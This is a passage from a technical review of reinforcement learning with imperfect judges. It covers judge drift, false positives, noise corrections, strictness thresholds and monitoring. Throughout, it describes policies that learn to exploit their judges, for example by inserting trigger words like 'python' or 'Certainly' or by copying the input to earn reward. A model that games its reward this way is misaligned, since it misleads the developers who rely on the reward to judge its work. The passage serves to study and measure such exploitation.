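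None of the five runs varies only whether the judge stays the same during training. A cleaner test would use two judges with the same recall and FPR but different mistakes, for example because they were trained on different labelled samples. Two policies would each train with one judge throughout, and a third would switch between the judges every few steps. The judges would have to stay equally accurate as the policies changed, which cross-scoring could check.

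The policy trained with alternating judges might do better. An exploit that works on only one of the two judges is rewarded about half the time, and Egashira and colleagues' policies didn't exploit "python" when it was rewarded that rarely. A changing judge can therefore protect against exploitation as well as disrupt learning.

Gupta and Joshi report one comparison that suggests the same thing, and outside labels can't explain its result. The reward was a scorer model's confidence in the policy's answer. With a frozen scorer, the policy had exploited the reward by about step 100. When the scorer was updated along with the policy, training remained stable for 150 steps. But the updated scorer may also have been more accurate, and in other studies the same kind of reward collapsed during longer runs.

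### A fail rate that moved between 3% and 19%

*When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a judge changing during training. The researchers trained an image model for virtual try-on, which shows a person wearing a chosen garment. In one run, the language model GPT-5-mini wrote a list of criteria for each pair of photographs and marked each generated image against the list. Nobody retrained GPT-5-mini, but the share of criteria it marked as failed varied widely.

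| Stage of training | Criteria failed |
|---|---|
| Steps 1–5 | 11% |
| Steps 6–19 | 14% |
| Around step 40 | 3% |
| Around step 60 | 15% |
| End of the run | 19% |

Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality, which makes the reward "non-stationary rather than merely noisy". But each figure comes from a different set of images, and they don't report rescoring any stored images, so the figures can't show that the judge would have given the same image a different verdict later.

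The images also probably differed in quality, and the differences suggest policy shift. In a separate evaluation, the policy's average error score was about 6.0 before training, 5.1 at step 40 and 5.6 at step 60, so the images were best when the fail rate was lowest. Ikezogwo and colleagues describe the decline after step 40 as overfitting to the reward. They also observed that this policy blurred the details of garments, probably because smooth images passed the criteria more easily.

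Image quality doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the images at step 60 had fewer errors than before training but failed more criteria than in the first five steps. Different lists of criteria could account for this. The logs for the paper's main method contain 24 images per step, eight for each of three prompts. If the rubric run was the same size, the figure for steps 1–5 covers only about 15 prompts, and a few strict lists could move it by several points. The company hosting the judge could also have changed the judge without notice, a risk that Ikezogwo and colleagues acknowledge.

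To separate these explanations, the judge could rescore the images from steps 1–5 at the end of training, using their original lists. A fail rate near 11% would mean the judge had stayed the same, and one near 19% would be strong evidence that it had changed. Scoring the images twice on the same day would show how much of any difference was noise.

The same study gives an example of an error that rescaling can't repair. In another run, the judge listed each image's errors, and the reward depended on that list. For a dress with long sleeves, the judge found no errors in an image without the sleeves and two in an image with them, so the worse image got the higher reward. Ikezogwo and colleagues also rescale each group's rewards using the median and spread, then pass them through an S-shaped curve, but they point out that this keeps the images in the same order and so preserves the mistake.

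GRPO's own normalisation would cancel the linear part of that rescaling, so any benefit must come from the curve, which reduces the influence of extreme scores. Rescaling lowered the average error score of the paper's main method only slightly, from 5.26 to 5.20.

### What does freezing a judge isolate?

In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) train chemical language models on pairs of opposite tasks, such as describing a molecule in words and reconstructing it from the description. While the policy learns one task, a frozen copy of the starting model serves as the judge. When the policy describes a molecule, the reward is the average log-probability that the judge gives to the original molecule based on the description, plus a bonus for a valid format. Kong and colleagues argue that freezing makes the judge a "strict control variable" and proves that the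 improvement comes from the round-trip objective rather than from training two models together.

Freezing the judge rules out growing leniency as the reason for a rising reward, but the policy can still exploit a frozen judge. In the study's retrosynthesis task, the policy is given a product and must name the chemicals needed to make it. A policy that copies the product as its answer makes it very easy for the judge to recover the product, so it earns a high reward for a useless answer.

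The format check blocks this trick by requiring several distinct, valid chemicals. The trained model gave exactly the right answer for 32.3% of products with the check and 15.7% without it. The latter is about half the model's 31.1% before reinforcement learning. The judge was frozen in both runs, so a change in the judge can't explain the drop.

To show that the round-trip objective caused the gains, Kong and colleagues needed to compare it with another reward. They did so in one experiment by rewarding the model only for confidence in its own text. The model's score for describing molecules, based on word overlap with reference descriptions, rose from 0.286 to 0.390 with this reward and to 0.447 with the round-trip reward. The confidence reward alone therefore produced almost two thirds of the gain. This comparison is much more informative about the cause of the improvement than freezing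 the judge is.

The study also can't show whether freezing the judge was better than updating it, because no run updated the judge while the policy trained. In an iterative version, the judge changed only between phases, when the improved model became the judge for the opposite task. Performance generally kept rising over four rounds, but each round also changed the policy's starting point and the task it was learning. No run kept the original judge for the same number of rounds. Kong and colleagues leave joint updating to future work.

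### What can a training log reveal?

A developer can detect a change in the judge by comparing two of its verdicts on the same text, without knowing which outputs are good. False positives are harder to detect. Moya and colleagues proved that training data alone can't reveal them, even when the log includes every prompt, output, verdict, probability and gradient.

The argument compares two worlds with the same judge and starting policy, one where every accepted output is good and one where some are bad. Training uses only the verdicts, so it produces the same distribution of logs in both worlds. Any monitor based on the log will raise an alarm equally often whether or not there are false positives.

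Knowing that false positives exist doesn't tell us which accepted outputs they are. For any accepted output, there is a possible world in which the monitor's label for that output is wrong at least half the time. A training rule based only on the log also can't guarantee fewer false positives without losing good outputs. If the good and bad labels of the accepted outputs are swapped between two possible worlds, an update that removes false positives in one world removes good outputs in the other.

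Moya and colleagues assume a fixed judge that accepts every good output, and a monitor that knows nothing else about what counts as correct. But developers often know something about the task. If a maths problem has one answer and the judge accepts both 12 and 15, at least one of those verdicts is a false positive. Developers can also compare versions of a judge that has changed. If two versions disagree on 20% of stored outputs, their error rates on those outputs must add up to at least 20%. Neither comparison shows which verdicts are wrong.

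Independent labels make it possible to tell a changing judge from an imprecise one, because they rule out every explanation that contradicts them. Cross-scoring therefore needs labels as well as saved models. Without labels, the developer in the invented example would see the new judge accept fewer of the new outputs than the old judge did, but couldn't tell whether the new judge was making fewer false positives or had started to reject good work.

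### How close have experiments come?

None of the studies described so far combines cross-scoring with the full set of training runs, though several include parts of the design. Wang measured frozen judges on the policy's outputs throughout training, which fills one row of the cross-scoring table. Li and colleagues did the same for their frozen maths judge, rescoring answers from different stages of training. Han and colleagues trained policies on both frozen and updated judges but did not score one run's outputs with the other's judge. Zhou and colleagues scored every policy with every judge but did no training.

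Gupta and Joshi note that almost all the error rates in their survey come from fixed sets of outputs. They recommend that future studies report a judge's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. If the judge is frozen and the prompts stay the same, the difference between these rates would measure policy shift directly. If the judge is updated, the rates would fill only two of the four cells in the invented table, 0.30 and 0.35, which are close because a large policy shift and a large judge change almost cancel. To fill in the other two cells, researchers would only need to keep the original judge and the starting policy's labelled outputs until the end of training, then score the final policy's outputs with the original judge and the starting policy's outputs with the updated judge.

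## What reduces the harm, and against which errors?

Some remedies for a judge's mistakes assume that the errors are random and fail when the policy can exploit them. Others remove false positives but also make the judge reject more good work. Developers therefore need to know which errors their judge makes before they choose a remedy.

### How strict should the judge be?

Many judges produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. Raising the threshold lowers both the FPR and recall. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *OS-Themis* for giving up some recall to gain precision, once recall is high enough for good outputs to earn regular rewards. They argue that rewarded failures push the policy towards bad behaviour, while missed successes mostly slow learning.

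OS-Themis judges agents that operate phone and computer apps. One model picks the milestones in an attempt, such as reaching the camera preview, and another checks each milestone against screenshots. A reviewer then looks for gaps in the evidence, and a final model accepts or rejects the attempt. On 1,409 labelled attempts, about half of them successful, adding a strict reviewer raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% but lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3%.

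The paper's own derivation also makes the average update proportional to J. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers recall by δ and the FPR by Δ. Then

precision rises if TPR·Δ > FPR·δ

J rises if Δ > δ

Any useful judge has a TPR above its FPR, so the condition for precision is easier to meet. Precision and J favor different thresholds whenever a change meets that condition but not the one for J. The table compares three judges at a base rate of 0.2. The last two columns show the average advantage of good outputs minus that of bad ones under standard GRPO, assuming random errors.

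| Judge | Recall | FPR | J | Precision | Gap, large groups | Gap, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 1.31 | 1.21 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.64 | 1.43 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1.50 | 1.10 |

The middle judge has higher J and precision than the lenient one, so it is better by both measures. The strict judge lowers FPR by a further 0.08 but also lowers recall by 0.30, so it has higher precision than the middle judge but lower J.

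Under standard GRPO, whether the strict or the lenient judge gives a clearer signal depends on group size. In large groups the strict judge does, despite its lower J, because false positives raise the standard deviation of rewards on hard tasks. In groups of eight the lenient judge does, because the strict judge rejects all eight outputs in 37% of groups, compared with 1% for the lenient judge.

Maximising J makes sense if errors are random and the average update determines the outcome. Maximising precision makes sense if a false positive does more harm than a missed success, as it does when the policy can learn to trigger it repeatedly. But precision doesn't measure whether the policy can learn this. For example, all the strict judge's false positives might contain the same phrase, which the policy could then learn to write.

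The best threshold also changes during training. At a base rate of 0.8, the lenient judge's large-group gap is 1.69, compared with 0.98 for the strict judge. The developer should loosen the threshold as the policy improves if errors are random, but doing so makes the problem worse if the policy is learning to exploit the judge.

Precision is a bad target on its own. When Li and colleagues removed the final model and accepted an attempt only if every milestone passed, precision was still 89.7%, but recall fell to 5%. That puts J at about 0.04, so the judge would provide almost no signal.

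### What OS-Themis achieved in training

Li and colleagues compared OS-Themis with ZeroGUI, a simpler judge that receives only the last two screenshots. They trained two policies on 96 phone tasks, with four attempts per task, then tested them on AndroidWorld, a benchmark that scores phone tasks by fixed rules.

| Source of the reward | 4B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 45.3 | 47.6 |
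| ZeroGUI with a 235B model | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| OS-Themis with an 8B model | 50.9 | 53.4 |
| OS-Themis with a 235B model | 51.3 | 54.7 |

With the 235B model, OS-Themis had both higher precision and higher recall than ZeroGUI, so its better results don't show whether giving up recall for precision helps. Comparing OS-Themis using the 8B model with ZeroGUI using the 235B model comes closer to testing this. On the labelled phone attempts, OS-Themis had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.79, while ZeroGUI had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.90. These figures imply false positive rates of about 0.07 for OS-Themis and 0.26 for ZeroGUI. The policies trained with OS-Themis were better by 4.8 and 1.7 points.

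However, it also had the higher J, at about 0.72 compared with 0.64. The strict reviewer also raised J, from about 0.74 to 0.76. So the results support removing false positives when this lowers recall only a little, but they don't show whether to keep removing them once J starts to fall. Each setting also has only one score, and the judges differ in more than strictness. A direct test would train policies on one judge at two thresholds, such as the middle and strict settings above.

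### Correcting the update for random errors

If the errors are random and the developer knows their rates, an algorithm can try to undo them without changing the judge. Cai and colleagues derive two corrections. The backward correction starts from the expected reward, FPR + J·r*, and solves for the true reward:

r̂ = (r − FPR) / J

The correction needs both error rates. With the lenient judge, an accepted output scores 1.08 and a rejected one −0.46, so good outputs average 1 and bad ones average 0, as they would with a perfect judge. Dividing by J also amplifies the noise. When J is 0.1, the corrected scores for acceptance and rejection differ by 10.

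The forward correction weights each output's contribution to the update directly. An accepted output gets 1 − TPR and a rejected one gets −TPR. The average weights are then

good output: TPR·(1 − TPR) − (1 − TPR)·TPR = 0

bad output: FPR·(1 − TPR) − (1 − FPR)·TPR = −J

This correction gives bad outputs an average weight of −J and good outputs an average weight of zero. Adding the same constant to every weight doesn't change the expected update, so the effect is the same as giving good outputs an average weight of J and bad outputs zero. The correction requires only the false-negative rate, 1 − TPR, and doesn't divide by J.

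GRPO's normalisation would cancel both corrections, because each only rescales and shifts the judge's reward. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the division by the group's standard deviation and put the corrected values directly into GRPO's clipped objective.

It is less clear how the corrections help. In the backward version, the FPR cancels when the algorithm subtracts a baseline, leaving a factor of 1/J that makes every update larger, so Egashira and colleagues describe the method as effectively a change in learning rate. The forward weight is the judge's reward minus a constant. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such a constant affects training only through practical details such as clipping and small batches. When they gave the forward correction the wrong false-negative rate, performance barely changed. Some of the reported gains may therefore come from dropping the normalisation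 rather than from knowing the error rates.

### What the corrections gained

When errors were random, with a false-positive rate of 0.10 and a false-negative rate of 0.20, the backward and forward corrections both brought most policies close to the results of training with clean rewards. In a harder test, Cai and colleagues set the false-positive rate at 0.20 and made the false-negative rate 0.05 or 0.45 depending on the answer's format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% across six maths benchmarks before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

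The uncorrected result is odd because J was 0.75 for some formats and 0.35 for others, and at those values the theory of random errors predicts slower learning, not a drop in performance. Uncorrected noise also lowered a Llama model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%, while training with clean rewards left the score unchanged. Something beyond a weaker average signal seems to have damaged these runs, so the improvement of about 14 points may reflect an unstable baseline as much as the corrections.

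To study real errors, Cai and colleagues used a rule checker that rejects some correct answers. They estimated its false-negative rate by sending a random 10% of its rejections to TinyV, a small reviewer trained by Xu and colleagues. Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 answers and TinyV overturns 10 of the 70 rejections it reviews. That implies about 100 false negatives among all 700 rejections, so the estimated false-negative rate is 100/(300 + 100), or 25%. The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks.

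| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rules | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Rules and reviewer | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Rules, reviewer and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat the rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Overturning rejections without the correction did worse than the rules for three of the four models. This is hard to reconcile with the gains Xu and colleagues reported for the same reviewer. The language-model judge did worst in every column and left Llama below its starting point.

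None of this tests the correction of real false positives, because the estimate assumes that the rule checker makes almost none. For a lenient judge, the false positive rate is usually the unknown, and the developer would have to measure it by checking accepted outputs.

El Mansouri and colleagues' *Noise-Corrected GRPO* applies the same idea as the backward correction. It estimates how often rewards flip in each direction and uses the estimates to remove the bias. With the errors of a realistic reward model, the largest reported gains are 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 on code. These gains come from the set-up described earlier, with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes, where a weaker signal is especially harmful.

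### Why a correction can't repair a wrong answer key

The forward correction did not restore the lost accuracy when Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with a model's own mistakes. It failed because, on a mislabelled question, the judge always rejects the right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer. Recall on that question is zero and the FPR is above zero, so J is negative there even if it is high on average.

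Using the average TPR, the forward correction gives the accepted wrong answer a weight of 1 − TPR and the rejected right answer a weight of −TPR. The wrong answer's weight is therefore higher by 1, whatever TPR the developer supplies. The backward correction also gives the wrong answer the higher weight as long as the average J is positive. In Cai and colleagues' format-dependent test, by contrast, J varied between formats but was positive for all of them, so the corrections never had to reverse a preference.

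The same limit applies to trigger words. Cai and colleagues show that when errors depend on features of the output, the correction leaves a bias equal to the covariance between the judge's mistakes and the direction in which the output moves the policy. They recommend combining the correction with a more robust judge, so someone still has to find out which verdicts are wrong.

### Occasional use of a trusted check

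A trusted check may be impractical to run on every update but feasible to run on some. Egashira and colleagues tested this partial use in their arithmetic experiments by switching between the faulty checker and the correct one.

Using the correct checker once every 10 steps mostly prevented the plateaus that some errors normally caused, though true performance still rose more slowly than in the clean run. For "python", the error that caused a collapse, the same schedule slowed the collapse only slightly, but using the correct checker every second step prevented it.

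How often the correct checker runs may matter because it changes the average reward for a wrong answer. A wrong answer containing "python" earns 0.9 on average if the correct checker runs every 10 steps, and 0.5 if it runs every second step. Honest attempts can average more than 0.5 much sooner than they can average more than 0.9, as with the checker that accepted the word only half the time.

The correct checker usually didn't remove the trigger. In most runs the false positive rate still rose to nearly 100%, because the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, which earned full reward from both checkers. The faulty checker then accepted everything and provided no signal, so nearly all further learning came from the steps that used the correct checker. A run trained on those steps alone would show whether the faulty checker still contributed anything.

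This remedy also leaves the policy dependent on accurate checks in any further training. If the developer later continues training with only the faulty checker, the policy loses no reward by keeping the trigger and dropping the arithmetic.

Making the judge stricter has less predictable effects, because a rule that removes rewards can block an exploit in one model and seriously harm another. Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" error with a rule that rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using the English trigger, and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same combination, although the "Certainly" error alone had caused only a plateau.

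### Retraining the judge on the errors it makes

Trusted labels can also be used to retrain the judge. Han and colleagues' experiments suggest labeling the policy's latest outputs for this, since extra training of the judge beforehand did not prevent a collapse.

Every false positive is an accepted output, so the developer can find them faster by labelling only accepted outputs. At a base rate of 0.2, the lenient judge accepts 430 of 1,000 outputs, 240 of which are bad. A random sample of 100 accepted outputs would therefore contain about 56 false positives, compared with 24 in a sample of 100 from all outputs. The developer also needs confirmed good outputs for the retraining data.

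Fixing mistakes that recur across prompts helps more than fixing isolated ones, so a developer with few labels should group the false positives by what they have in common and start with the largest group.

Changing the judge's instructions is cheaper but less reliable, as Liu and colleagues found when they warned their reference judge about the fake-rule trick.

### Asking the judge several times, or about several things

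vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent trained on hundreds of real devices. A language model judges each attempt several times and takes a majority vote. This helps only if the judge's mistakes vary from one reading to the next.

Taking a majority vote over independent calls to the judge reduces false positives only on bad outputs that the judge accepts less than half the time. If the judge accepts a bad output with probability 0.3 on each call, a majority of five votes accepts it 16% of the time. If the judge instead always accepts the same 30% of bad outputs and rejects the rest, voting changes nothing. For a bad output that the judge accepts with probability 0.6, voting raises the acceptance rate to 68%. Requiring all five votes would lower that to 8%, but a good output that passes each vote with probability 0.95 would then pass only 77% of the time.

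Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off on their labelled attempts when they combined several models' verdicts by majority, by unanimous agreement or by a single vote in favour. Voting therefore helps with inconsistent verdicts, and requiring unanimity also makes the judge stricter, but a policy that has found a trick that reliably fools the judge will still pass every vote.

vivo AI Lab also breaks the verdict into parts. The judge counts the sub-goals a task requires and how many the agent completed, and the reward for the attempt is

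0.5 × (completed / required) + 0.5 × (required / steps taken)

The second half discourages detours. Another score rates each step as necessary, useless or harmful. Judging each item separately gives partial credit and makes a wrong verdict easier to trace, but the formula that combines the items can introduce its own false positives.

On a task with four sub-goals, an agent that completes all four in 12 steps earns a reward of 0.67, while one that completes two in four steps and then stops earns 0.75. The failed attempt gets the higher reward even though every count is correct. The per-step scores don't directly offset this, because the algorithm centres them within each attempt. Capping the second half of the formula wouldn't change this example, but awarding it only for completed tasks would. The finished agent scored 84.9% on AndroidWorld, so the formula didn't prevent good results, but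 that score reflects the whole training pipeline and can't be attributed to the judge.

### Weighting instead of filtering

A developer who can't improve a poor judge can give it less influence. A verifier with a precision of 25% to 39% reportedly helped training as a soft weight but hurt it as a hard filter. At that precision, 61% to 75% of the outputs that pass the filter are bad. The filter also discards any good outputs that the verifier rejects. A soft weight changes how much each output counts, but the rest of the training signal can still correct some of the verifier's mistakes.

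Hard filters can work when the judge is accurate. Li and colleagues used OS-Themis to select attempts for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the selected examples. This raised the two policies' AndroidWorld scores by 6.9 and 5.0 points, while fine-tuning on all 15,110 attempts made both worse. Giving the judge little influence is therefore a remedy for low precision, but it also limits what a good judge can contribute. It doesn't give lasting protection against exploitation, because even a small weight favours outputs with the trigger.

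### What to measure during training

The gap between the judge's average reward and the true success rate is a tempting single measure, but it can hide large errors. If p is the base rate, the gap is

FPR·(1 − p) − (1 − TPR)·p

If half the outputs are good and the false positive and false negative rates are both 30%, the errors cancel, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true share of good outputs is zero. The developer therefore needs to measure the false positive rate and recall separately, on outputs from the current policy.

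This doesn't require generating extra text. Egashira and colleagues calculated both rates from the 256 outputs that each training step already produced, and they used every problem only once so that memorised answers couldn't distort the results. Where labels are expensive, the developer can check random samples of accepted and rejected outputs and extrapolate from each sample to its whole group, as Cai and colleagues did for rejections. About 100 bad outputs are enough to estimate an FPR of 0.30 to within 9 percentage points. Estimating recall on hard tasks takes more labels, because good outputs are rare.

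The checks must also be frequent. With the near-miss checker, the FPR approached 100% by about step 50 of 500, so measuring it only at the start and end would not have shown when this happened. Between checks, monitoring the share of groups in which the judge accepts every output requires no labels. A sharp rise means learning is about to stop, but only labels can show whether the policy has mastered the task or learned to fool the judge.

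Measuring an oracle reward on separate problems shows whether the policy is actually improving. In their phone experiments, Li and colleagues used rule-based checks on 64 held-out tasks as the main measure of success and the judge's reward only as a supplement. With 64 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the 95% interval is about 12 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not to compare two good judges.

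Running several seeds matters most when the judge is poor. Egashira and colleagues' scores varied more from seed to seed with systematic false positives. Given the spread in Plesner and colleagues' code experiments, a comparison with three seeds per arm would have a standard error of about 0.01 with executed tests and about 0.09 when half of all groups had flipped rewards. In the second case, an apparent gain of 0.05 from a remedy could be noise.
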